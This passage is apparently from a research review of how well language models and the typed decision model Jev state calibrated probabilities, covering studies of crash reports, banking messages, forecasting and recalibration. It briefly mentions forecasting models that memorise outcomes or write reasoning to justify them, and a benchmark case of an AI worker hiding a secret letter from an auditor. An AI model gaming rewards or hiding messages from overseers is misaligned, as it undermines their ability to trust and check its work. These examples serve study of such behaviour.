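| Same confidence for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Better self-knowledge | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Lowering every confidence by the same amount removes most of the ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged. It also lowers the Brier score a lot, so a better Brier score doesn't prove that the model has better self-knowledge. However, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that the Brier score can be split into a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement is the Brier score the model would get if each stated confidence were replaced by the actual share of right answers at that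 confidence. Like AUROC, it improves only when the model gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

For this reason, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) interprets ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports AUROC and a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This version of ECE doesn't solve the problem, because lowering every confidence would reduce it too.

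AUROC can also mislead when a test mixes subjects. Suppose a model gives every geography answer a confidence of 0.9 and every tax answer 0.3, matching its accuracy in each subject. With equal numbers of questions, its overall AUROC is 0.81, but its AUROC within each subject is 0.50. The model has learned which subject is harder, but not which answers within a subject are more likely to be right. A customer who asks only about tax would see 0.3 every time, so the AUROC within that subject is the one that matters to them.

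*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the opposite combination in several families of models, which separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE. Recalibration can correct a high ECE, but it can't supply missing information. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained a model to estimate how likely other models' answers are to be right, leaving whole subject areas out of training. Recalibrating the model on about 100 labelled examples from the missing area restored its calibration but not the discrimination lost by leaving the area out.

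Training can make a model less confident about what it knows as well as what it doesn't. In the blog post *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, kalomaze trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic questions about real and invented researchers, to stop it making up biographies for invented people. In early runs, the model also became more likely to deny knowing real people, which kalomaze could see only because the test included them. Balancing the two kinds of question and limiting the reward fixed this. The post gives one example of the training carrying over to a different kind of prompt, which is too little to judge transfer.

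### From general knowledge to medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) report both ECE and AUROC on new subjects in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on academic questions, school maths and trivia. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. If answers that appeared nine times out of ten were right 60% of the time, the target confidence would be about 0.6.

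On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.42–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. It improved less on new subjects. The "after" columns are for the model trained only to state its confidence, and the "both tasks" columns are for a model also trained to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC, both tasks | ECE before | ECE after | ECE, both tasks |
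|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

AUROC rose on all three tests, which is good evidence that some self-knowledge transfers. The gains are small, though, and an ECE of 0.15 to 0.20 is several times the error on the training subjects. On TruthfulQA, the model got better at ranking its answers, but its calibration got worse.

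The result also fits what Yax and colleagues found, because the targets came from the consistency of the model's own answers. Steyvers and colleagues checked this by training the model to state its consistency without converting it into a share of right answers. AUROC was about the same either way, but the conversion reduced ECE on the training subjects by 0.27 on average. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore came from consistency, and the conversion taught it the right level of confidence.

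Transfer between kinds of question was worse than transfer between subjects. Training GPT-4.1-mini to compare two questions didn't improve the confidence it stated for single questions, and training it on single questions didn't improve its comparisons. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1-mini's performance on both, but it left Llama-3.1-70B worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did. Developers who find a model well calibrated on yes/no questions should therefore check other question types separately.

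### Confidence in longer texts

In an earlier study, *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) tested transfer from short factual questions to whole paragraphs. They wanted a model to write paragraphs whose readers could make calibrated predictions. They started with Llama 2 7B and questions from TriviaQA. For each question, the model wrote several paragraphs on the topic, and a second model merged them into one, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. They then trained Llama 2 to imitate the merged paragraphs.

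In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer.

Band and colleagues compared this model with one trained by reinforcement learning only to get facts right. On TriviaQA, both simulated and human readers made predictions that had a much lower ECE with this model and were at least as accurate. The advantage held on Jeopardy questions with simulated readers, and on biographies of 500 people, a task the model had never trained on.

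The reliability diagrams also rule out a constant forecaster, since the model used a wide range of confidences. On trivia, those confidences were close to the actual frequencies, which a model that had merely become less confident about everything would not achieve. Calibration was reasonable on the biographies, which were a harder test.

However, Jeopardy tests general knowledge, as TriviaQA does, so the change of subject was small. The biographies changed the task more than the kind of knowledge it required. Band and colleagues also attribute part of the higher accuracy on biographies to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

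### Training on questions about the future

Forecasting questions are useful for training confidence because the answers come from events, so a model that writes the questions can't pass on its own misconceptions through the answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The data are partly synthetic because models wrote the questions, but the answers came from reported events.

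The questions needed a lot of filtering. Over 40% of those that passed the first checks contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the forecasts worse. Chandak and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, giving it up to five extracts from articles published at least a month before the answer was due.

They compared three rewards. The correctness-only reward gave poor calibration. The RLCR reward improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because RLCR gives little incentive to guess on hard questions. A guess with an honestly stated 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025, against 0 for "Unknown". The third reward added one more point to RLCR for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.0525. With this reward, "Unknown" fell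 to about 4% of answers, accuracy rose and calibration was just as good.

Chandak and colleagues tested their final model on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets that weren't in the training data. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. They also report better calibration on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, none of which involve forecasting. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Small models get nearly every SimpleQA question wrong, so a model could greatly improve its calibration there just by lowering its confidence across the board.

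The format of the questions mattered here too. Training only on questions with free-form answers didn't improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The final training set therefore included 2,000 yes/no questions.

Other researchers have used real outcomes in a similar way:

- *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward. In one version, a missing or unreadable forecast cost 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5, so the model gained nothing by failing to answer.
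- *Future-as-Label* (2026) used the logarithmic score and tested the model on 500 generated questions and 293 from Metaculus. The trained model had better Brier scores than its starting model and larger models on both sets.
- *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents for eight days on questions whose outcomes weren't yet known, and reports better predictions on a fixed set of 500 questions.

These are mostly tests on new events, not new subjects. The last two papers measure calibration with ECE alongside the Brier score. Xu et al. (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that nobody has tested whether the skills of a model trained on generated news questions carry over to expert tournaments or real-money bets.

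Training on real outcomes doesn't guarantee moderate confidence either. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from early outcome-based training at 5 to 10%, but warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% if training goes on too long. Each event happens only once, so a model trained repeatedly on the same question can lower its penalty by memorising the outcome. Xu et al. describe a related risk, that a model learns to produce reasoning that justifies whatever happened.

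### The same questions in other languages

Translation gives a cleaner test of transfer because it changes the text but not the question. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open typed decision models on the same questions in 14 languages. For each model, they found the lowest confidence cut-off at which accepted English answers were 95% accurate, then applied it to the other languages.

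| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell when the models had more trouble, but on average only half as much as accuracy did. In Tamil, the share of wrong answers among those a program would accept doubled from 5% to 10%.

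The models were also worse at ranking their answers in other languages, with AUROC falling from 0.889 in English to an average of 0.867. Restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil required accepting only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English. Recalibrating each language on 500 labelled examples reduced ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Applying the English adjustment to other languages instead left the models underconfident.

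Du and colleagues also trained models themselves, which helps separate the effect of calibration training from that of the starting model. An untrained version of Gemma 4 was about as confident in other languages as in English, although its accuracy was 2.8 points lower. Training with ordinary cross-entropy brought its confidence closer to its accuracy but didn't narrow the accuracy gap between languages. Training in English alone reduced two Qwen models' overconfidence in other languages, relative to English, from 2.5 points to 0.9 and 1.2. Some calibration therefore carries over to languages that weren't used in the calibration training.

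Other studies suggest that the problem is common in language models. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA3 had an average ECE of 23.1% outside English and 4.6% in English. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues found that training on widely used languages made models more confident in rarer ones with little or no gain in accuracy. They reduced this effect with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct answer slightly below 1, but Du and colleagues saw no benefit from it in decision models.

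*Shared Doubt* (2026) trained probes to estimate confidence in some languages and tested them in others. Calibration carried over best when the model's accuracy was similar in both sets of languages. The same should apply to new subjects and harder questions.

In their last experiment, which bears on synthetic data, Du and colleagues gave the models the same test questions in two translations, one by people and one by a language model. In all 23 comparisons, the models scored higher on the machine translation, and they were less overconfident. On a reading test in Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points below English with the human translation but only 6.2 points below with the machine one, so a developer who tested only on the machine translation would have missed more than half of the drop.

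## How well Jev's probabilities match labelled data

TypeSafe judges Jev by its agreement with larger models, so evidence of how well its probabilities match labelled data has to come from outsiders. The direction of the error differed between their tests, with Jev's probabilities mostly too moderate on police reports and too high on messages to a bank.

### Police crash reports

In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev 1.13.0 to extract facts from Texas police officers' written accounts of road crashes. Sixteen of their questions were Noul questions, such as whether the account says that a driver fell asleep. Three coders with graduate training in transport safety then answered the same questions about 400 accounts, using the same written criteria and without seeing Jev's answers. Their answers gave 2,416 usable labels, which record what the officer wrote and not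 necessarily what happened.

Rafe and Das describe the relationship between Jev's probabilities and the labels with a calibration slope. They convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. They then fit a straight line:

log-odds of the observed frequency = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If the slope b is above 1, the stated probabilities are too close to 0.5, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. Jev's slope was 1.63. With a = 0, that would mean that statements given 0.90 are true 97% of the time and statements given 0.10 only 3% of the time. But a was −0.82, which lowers all the frequencies. The fitted line gives:

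| Stated probability | Frequency on the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.70 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 99.9% |

Calling Jev underconfident here is therefore only roughly right. Its probabilities are too low above about 0.79 and too high below that. This means Jev is underconfident about its "no" answers and its stronger "yes" answers, but overconfident about its weaker "yes" answers.

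The low probabilities matter most, because nearly all the accounts got a probability close to 0 or 1 and most of the statements were false. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, but only 2.7% of the statements were true. This 2.1-point gap makes up nearly all of its ECE of 0.0231. A safety office that added up Jev's probabilities to count crashes would get a total about 80% too high. The probabilities are still informative, as their average Brier score is about 83% lower than always predicting the base rate would give.

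Rafe and Das gave the same accounts and criteria to two chat models and asked them to write down a probability for each statement. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found) in one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | F1 | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.023 | 1.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.028 | 2.55 |
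| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.003 | 0.98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much better calibrated than Jev, although it only wrote its probabilities as text. The difference in F1 between the two may be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate and the worst calibrated. The comparison somewhat favours the chat models, because they could reason before answering. Even so, users can't assume that a model marketed for its calibration is better calibrated than one that isn't.

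### Messages to a bank

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that Jev 1.13 was clearly overconfident. It picked the right label for 79.5% of the messages, but its average confidence was 88.1%. The messages came from the public Banking77 dataset, which has 77 labels for what the customer wants. Islam is a data engineer at the firm Verne, and this is the company's own test, published on its blog.

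The error varied with Jev's confidence. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. Suppose a bank gains 1 from each message it routes correctly and loses 1 from each mistake. At a confidence of 0.65, the bank would expect to gain an average of 0.30 per message, but at 44% accuracy it would lose 0.12.

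Islam's figures use the confidence value that Jev returns with its answer, which turns out to be simpler than a general measure of how concentrated the probabilities are. According to Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, TypeSafe's documentation gives the formula

confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

for K options, where p is the probability of the chosen one. With 77 options, a probability of 0.65 becomes a confidence of 0.645, so the difference hardly affects Islam's test. With two options, a probability of 0.90 becomes a confidence of 0.80. A reliability diagram based on this value would make a perfectly calibrated model look underconfident.

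Deußer and colleagues tested Jev 1.13.0 on 37 public datasets without giving it any examples. Its accuracy on Banking77 was 79.7%, almost the same as in Islam's test, but its ECE across all Choice questions was 0.028, compared with 0.086 in Islam's test. The two results are compatible because Banking77 supplied only about 1% of the Choice questions, while a single reading-comprehension dataset supplied about 39%. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets with Choice questions, so a customer with one kind of task could see an error much larger than 0.028.

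Some of the overconfidence may come from the labels. Deußer and colleagues note that Banking77's categories partly overlap, so a reasonable answer can count as wrong. Rafe and Das left out 49 cases that their coders found unclear or disagreed about, which makes Jev's remaining answers look more accurate. These treatments of doubtful labels shift the measured calibration in opposite directions, but 49 cases are too few to explain the whole difference between the studies.

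### The direction of the error on other tasks

On artificial cases with clear-cut labels, Jev was underconfident. *TypedBench* (2026) tested version 1.13.0 on generated support tickets and phishing messages. Jev identified whether a message was phishing with 98.4% accuracy, but its calibration error was 0.123 on a smoothed version of ECE. Since only 1.6% of the answers were wrong, nearly all of that error must be underconfidence. The result was similar for identifying whether a customer was angry, with 99.7% accuracy and an error of 0.055. On a question about the type of attack, Jev got every answer right and its error was 0.014.

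*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of Jev 1.13 and the open model Laya, describes Jev's errors on this kind of benchmark as systematic underconfidence. Brom adds that when some mistakes are worse than others, acting on Jev's probabilities can be worse than acting on its top answer. For example, if a wrong action loses four times what a right one gains, a program that relies on the probabilities won't act on answers to which Jev assigns 0.75, even if 98% of them are right.

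Jev did worst on social science. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested version 1.13 on 15 tasks, such as recognising emotions, persuasion and political views. Its median ECE was 0.157. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, its ECE was 0.538, and its confident answers were right 38.3% of the time, hardly more than the base rate of 37.1%. Jev did much better on a task about features of Indian English, where its ECE of 0.063 was the lowest of the 22 models in that comparison.

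The table puts the results side by side:

| Test | Task | Source of the labels | Calibration error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafe and Das | Facts in crash reports | Three trained coders | 0.023 | Too moderate, and too high for rare facts |
| Islam | 77 kinds of banking message | Public dataset | 0.086 | Overconfident |
| Deußer and colleagues | 22 datasets with Choice questions | Public datasets | 0.028 overall | Overconfident on 20 |
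| *TypedBench* | Phishing or not | Generator | 0.123 | Underconfident |
| *TypedBench* | Angry customer or not | Generator | 0.055 | Underconfident |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Empathy in conversations | Research dataset | 0.538 | Overconfident |

Difficulty probably explains part of this pattern. A model that is nearly always right has little room to be overconfident, and a model whose confidence varies less than its accuracy will be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. RLCR showed the same pattern across its test datasets. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Jev was more than 95% accurate on five of the 22 datasets with Choice questions and must have been overconfident on at least three of those five.

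Calibration also depends on the type of question. In one study reviewed by Tang and Zheng, asking Jev a separate Noul question about each option and rescaling the answers to add up to 1 gave much better calibration than asking a single Choice question.

Comparisons with other models give little sign that Jev's training has a special advantage. *JEV versus LLMs* repeated seven published political science studies that had human labels. Jev was better calibrated than the token probabilities of GPT-6 Luna, a cheap commercial model, on all eight tasks where the paper compared the two. Luna's probabilities were extreme, with 74% of them below 0.01 or above 0.99 when it compared political parties. But Jev wasn't consistently better calibrated than Qwen3.8-27B, an open chat model. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, 19 language models wrote their confidence as text. Jev's median ECE was lower than that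 of 16 of them, but the best of the 19 had a median ECE of 0.066.

The typed format itself does not seem to improve calibration either. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model twice, once as a typed decision model and once to write its answer. After recalibration, both versions had an ECE of 0.050.

### Whether Jev ever reports zero

Published accounts differ on whether Jev ever assigns a probability of zero. Rafe and Das found no zeros in 2.4 million answers, whereas Islam reports that Jev gave the correct label a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of the messages.

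The two tests used different types of question. The 2.4 million answers were all to Noul questions, 16 for each of 150,000 accounts, and the lowest value was 0.01. Islam used a Choice question with 77 options. In *JEV versus LLMs*, 14.8% of the probabilities for Choice and Score questions were exactly 0, probably because Jev rounds anything below 0.005 to 0. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) also found 101 different two-decimal values on multiple-choice questions, which must include 0 because there are only 101 such values from 0.00 to 1.00. Jev therefore reports zeros for the options of Choice and Score questions, but nobody has yet seen one for a Noul question.

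The lower limit of 0.01 makes Noul unsuitable for counting rare events. If the police record phone use in 0.43% of crashes and every account gets at least 0.01, the average probability is at least 0.57 percentage points too high. Better training can't fix that while the lower limit stays at 0.01. Rafe and Das saw the effect most clearly with pregnancy. Jev's average probability that an account mentions a pregnant person was 1.18%, but only 0.12% of the accounts got a probability above 0.5. About 80% of the average came from accounts at exactly 0.01.

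In Choice questions, Jev showed a probability of 0 for the right label on about 76 of Islam's messages, roughly three in ten of its errors. A program that checks Jev's second and third choices can't recover the right label in these cases, because dozens of wrong labels also show 0. These zeros don't prove that Jev is miscalibrated, though. If about 70 labels each had a true probability of 0.0009, all of them would appear as 0, and one of them would still be right about 6% of the time.

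### What recalibration repaired

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a single number, T, before converting them into probabilities. Jev doesn't reveal its raw scores, but a user can get the same result from the probabilities:

new p_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more moderate, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. With T = 2, the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The user chooses the T that gives the best score, usually the logarithmic score, on labelled examples. The order of the options stays the same, so Jev's top answer doesn't change.

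Platt scaling uses two numbers and works on yes/no questions. It fits the same line as the calibration slope and then uses it as a correction:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Temperature scaling of a yes/no question is the special case in which a = 0 and b = 1/T. It can't change a probability of 0.5, because the log-odds of 0.5 are 0. It therefore couldn't fully calibrate the probabilities on the crash data, where statements given a probability of 0.5 were true only about 31% of the time.

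Rafe and Das fitted Platt scaling to half of the labelled accounts, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 50 different splits. ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069, and the slope fell from 1.63 to 0.97. Isotonic regression also reduced ECE to 0.0069. Labelling took about 3.4 hours per coder.

They then fitted a separate correction to each of the 11 questions with at least 20 true cases. This reduced ECE on ten of them, in some cases to almost zero. For drivers who fell asleep or were tired, it fell from 0.0159 to 0.0008. On the eleventh, mechanical defects, it rose slightly, from 0.0324 to 0.0339. The other five questions had too few true cases to fit a separate correction, so recalibration is hardest for rare events, where Jev's probabilities are already least suitable.

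Islam used temperature scaling on the bank messages. With 50 labelled messages, the median ECE over 50 splits fell from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400, it was 0.058, so the remaining error probably wasn't due to a shortage of labels. One temperature can't correct each part of the scale separately. When Jev gives one option 1.0 and the others 0, no temperature changes those probabilities, although 2.5% of those answers were wrong. Some of the remaining error may also be chance, since ECE tends to be too high when each bin has few examples.

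### What recalibration cannot repair

Neither method changes how Jev ranks cases on a yes/no question, so if Jev gives a false statement a higher probability than a true one, it will still do so after recalibration. For example, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.046 to 0.010 on the question of whether a vehicle was travelling the wrong way, but Jev's "yes" answers were right only 42% of the time, and it missed about a third of the true cases. Choosing a different cut-off didn't help. The user can at least see from calibrated probabilities that Jev's answers to such a question are unreliable.

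Rafe and Das found four questions on which Jev did badly. At least one of the two chat models did well on three of them with the same criteria, so the text contained the information needed for those three, and the weakness is in how Jev handles them. Better wording might help, but nobody has tested a rewording on new labels.

In other cases Jev ranks well and only the cut-off is wrong. On a dataset for detecting hidden instructions meant to manipulate a model, Deußer and colleagues found that every case Jev scored above 0.5 was an attack, but it scored half of the attacks below 0.5. Since the AUROC was 0.982, a lower cut-off would catch many more attacks with few false alarms. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, cut-offs chosen on 1,000 labelled examples raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75.

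A cut-off chosen this way can also give lower accuracy than the sample suggests. Suppose a company wants 95% accuracy among the answers it accepts automatically, and 95 of 100 accepted answers in a labelled sample are right. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If the company tried many cut-offs and kept the one that looked best, that cut-off's measured accuracy was probably partly due to luck.

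Brom measured how often such a promise fails. Choosing the cut-off that reached the target in the sample failed in 147 of 190 evaluations of Jev and Laya. A stricter method, Learn then Test, failed in none. It accepts a cut-off only when a sample result that good would be very unlikely if the true accuracy were below the target. Even with no mistakes, a company needs 59 labelled accepted answers before it can be 95% sure that their accuracy is at least 95%, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05.

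The guarantee covers only data like the sample. Brom set a cut-off for Jev on English requests and applied it to the same kind of request in 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). The guarantee of 95% accuracy held in only eight. A guarantee based on clean text also failed when requests contained ordinary typing mistakes. On two new sets of about 3,000 requests each, the cautious methods' guarantees held in four of six cases.

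Rafe and Das likewise warn that a recalibration fitted in one place will fail where the base rate differs. A company can fix this with new labels, but it can't always fix how well Jev's probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. Brom cites a study of regional languages in Indonesia in which Jev's calibration error didn't increase but this ranking got worse. The company would then have to accept fewer answers to keep the same accuracy.

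### Accuracy and escalation to larger models

A well-calibrated model can still be less accurate than the alternatives. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, Jev did worse than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks. The median gap was 11.6 points of macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the categories, on a scale from 0 to 100). On 12 tasks the difference was too large to attribute to chance. But Jev cost less, by a median factor of 44.

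Jev's price advantage depends heavily on which model it is compared with. *JEV versus LLMs* compared it with GPT-6 Luna, which needed only about four output tokens per answer. If the user can wait up to a day for results, Luna is cheaper on six of the seven tasks and costs about the same on the other. Luna was also clearly better than Jev on three of the studies and clearly worse on two. Jev was faster, taking 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision compared with 0.75 to 1.04 for Luna.

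A common compromise is to accept Jev's confident answers and send the rest to a larger model. Ibrahim and Zaki found that this matched or beat the larger model alone at a quarter to half of its cost. For example, if Jev costs 1/44 as much as the larger model and passes on 40% of the cases, the combination costs 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 times as much as the larger model alone. The combination can also be more accurate than the larger model if Jev does better on the cases it keeps.

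Jev's accepted answers are poorly calibrated, which limits how much a user can trust them. Before running the test, Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would be at least 85% accurate on the median task. The actual figure was 81.5%, and these answers covered 37.6% of the cases. Their prediction that Jev would be better calibrated than all 19 language models was also wrong.

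Escalation also can't correct a confident mistake, because confident answers are never sent to the larger model. On the empathy task, a user would have accepted many answers that were little better than guesses. Sending every case to a larger model wouldn't have helped much, since the best language model's macro-F1 was 31.4 and Jev's was 26.9. A small model trained on labelled examples of the task had reached 71.6 in an earlier study. A few hundred labels may help more than a larger model when the categories follow conventions that the question doesn't explain.

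In early studies that used Jev to judge the output of other models, Tang and Zheng also found that its confidence became less informative on adversarial examples, which are designed to mislead, and when there was no reference answer to compare with. If Jev's uncertain cases go to a stronger model, they recommend comparing Jev with a cheap language model that also passes on its uncertain cases, and if nothing further is done with those cases, with an ordinary classifier.

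People can also check the uncertain cases. Rafe and Das calculated what share of Jev's "yes" answers someone would have to check so that at least 90% of the unchecked ones are right. The share was 0.8% over all 16 questions, but 72.2% for wrong-way driving and zero for six other questions. An office that applied the overall figure to every question would therefore check far too few of the wrong-way cases. In Islam's test, about 58 to 60% of the messages could go without human review at a target of 95% accuracy.

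The number of false alarms also depends on the base rate. In Snowflake's synthetic test for sensitive information, Jev found 98.8% of the sensitive items but also flagged 17.9% of the clean ones, compared with 0.8% for Claude Opus 5. Three-quarters of the test items were sensitive, so about 94% of Jev's flags were right. If only 5% of a company's files were sensitive and the error rates stayed the same, about 77% of Jev's flags would be false alarms. Snowflake sells a competing product, and its test measured only accuracy.

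### What Jev may have seen in training

TypeSafe keeps its training data secret, so nobody outside the company knows which of these tasks were new to Jev. Banking77 and most of the datasets that Deußer and colleagues used have been public for years. If Jev learned their answers in training, it would be confident and right on them, so it would look more accurate and better calibrated than it would on a customer's data. Jev could have learned these answers even if its training data was purely synthetic.

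On MMLU, a public set of exam questions, Jev did better on questions that need a lot of calculation than on the others. This looks suspicious, because TypeSafe warns that Jev can't do arithmetic. The two open models that Deußer and colleagues tested did worse on those questions. Further checks ruled out shallow memorisation but not the possibility that Jev had memorised pairs of questions and answers, though Deußer and colleagues don't claim that it had.

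This problem is less serious for the crash study. The researchers used Jev's own probabilities to choose which accounts to label, so the labels didn't exist when TypeSafe trained version 1.13, and Jev couldn't have memorised them. But TypeSafe could still have trained Jev on many similar questions about accident reports. TypeSafe's synthetic data may also resemble the generated tickets and phishing messages in *TypedBench*.

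Nearly all the calibration figures are also for version 1.13. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) compares it with version 1.14 on medical tasks, but the other tests would have to be repeated to see whether their results still hold. Rafe and Das have released their question schema and scoring code, and Deußer and colleagues have published all of Jev's answers, so others can make that comparison as long as TypeSafe keeps the old version available.

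## Whether the stated numbers behave as probabilities

Some tests of a model's probabilities need no labelled data. If a question is about a fair coin, the right probability of heads follows from the question. If a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its opposite, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whichever statement is true.

### Dice and coins

Islam quotes a GitHub issue whose author used a Choice question to ask Jev about a fair die in 400 trials. Jev picked face 1 every time, with a mean probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. That accuracy is consistent with chance, since any guess about a fair die is right about 16.7% of the time, and the rate over 400 rolls can easily be two or three points higher. The stated probability, however, was far too high. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4, a program relying on it would bet on face 1 and lose about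 3 per roll.

Molas mentions that Jev reportedly gave a coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, but this comes from a social media post and is only an anecdote. Other researchers have found the same kind of error. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which Jev gave unequal probabilities to the six faces of a fair die. *Bongard* (2026), which presents the rival decision model Bongard, used 18 questions about coins, dice, card suits and tie-breaks. Jev gave heads a probability of 0.80, while Bongard gave it 0.500.

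Over all 18 questions, Jev's mean KL divergence from equal probabilities was 0.769, compared with 0.0009 for Bongard. KL divergence is the average extra logarithmic penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. Stating 0.80 for one side of a fair coin gives a divergence of about 0.2. Stating 0.829 for one face of a fair die, with the rest spread evenly over the other faces, gives about 1.06.

Four of the eight chat models in the same test answered "heads" 40 times out of 40. That is less of a failure than Jev's result, because Jev's numbers are supposed to be probabilities. The chat models only had to name a side, and always naming heads is as good a strategy as any.

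The closest thing to a reply from TypeSafe is its page on Jev's weaknesses, last reviewed two days after the launch. There, TypeSafe warns that the answers to separate questions may be inconsistent, and that a Choice is relative to the options offered while a Noul is absolute. That distinction doesn't justify the die result, because the question offers all six faces, which makes the relative and absolute probabilities the same.

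### Realistic cases with known probabilities

The cases in *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) are more realistic than questions about dice, which few companies will ask Jev, but their exact probabilities can still be calculated. In one case, an AI worker hides a secret letter at a fixed position in a file name half the time. The auditor knows that the secret is one of eight letters, and sees one of those eight at that position. This was certain to happen if the worker hid the secret, and had a chance of 8/26, or about 0.31, if it didn't. The odds that the worker hid the secret are therefore 1 to 0.31, which gives a probability of 0.765.

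The models had to learn such relationships from examples that showed only outcomes. With 25 examples, most of the models that gave the best probabilities for their price were decision models, including Jev. But GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest errors.

Jev's probabilities still differed noticeably from the true ones. When it predicted whether a journal would accept a paper, its mean KL divergence was 0.248 without examples and 0.203 with 50. A model that states 0.55 when the true chance is 0.24 has an error of 0.2. More examples also helped Jev on company defaults but made little difference on the hidden letters. On paper acceptance, GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, had a lower error than Jev without examples, at 0.199, but its error rose to 0.411 with 50.

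### The probability axioms

*Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (Li, He and Li, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether Jev's answers are consistent with one another. The test uses 160 cases, each with exactly one of three labels. In 100 cases, a hypothesis must be true given a premise, must be false, or might be either. In the other 60, passages from a medical study support the answer "yes", support "no", or leave the question open.

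For each label X, the researchers asked Jev 1.13 three Noul questions: whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked one Choice question, making ten questions per case. If the answers all come from one set of probabilities, they must satisfy the rules below. The researchers compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, using the probabilities Qwen gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

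| Rule for labels X, Y and Z | Jev's average violation | Qwen's average violation |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
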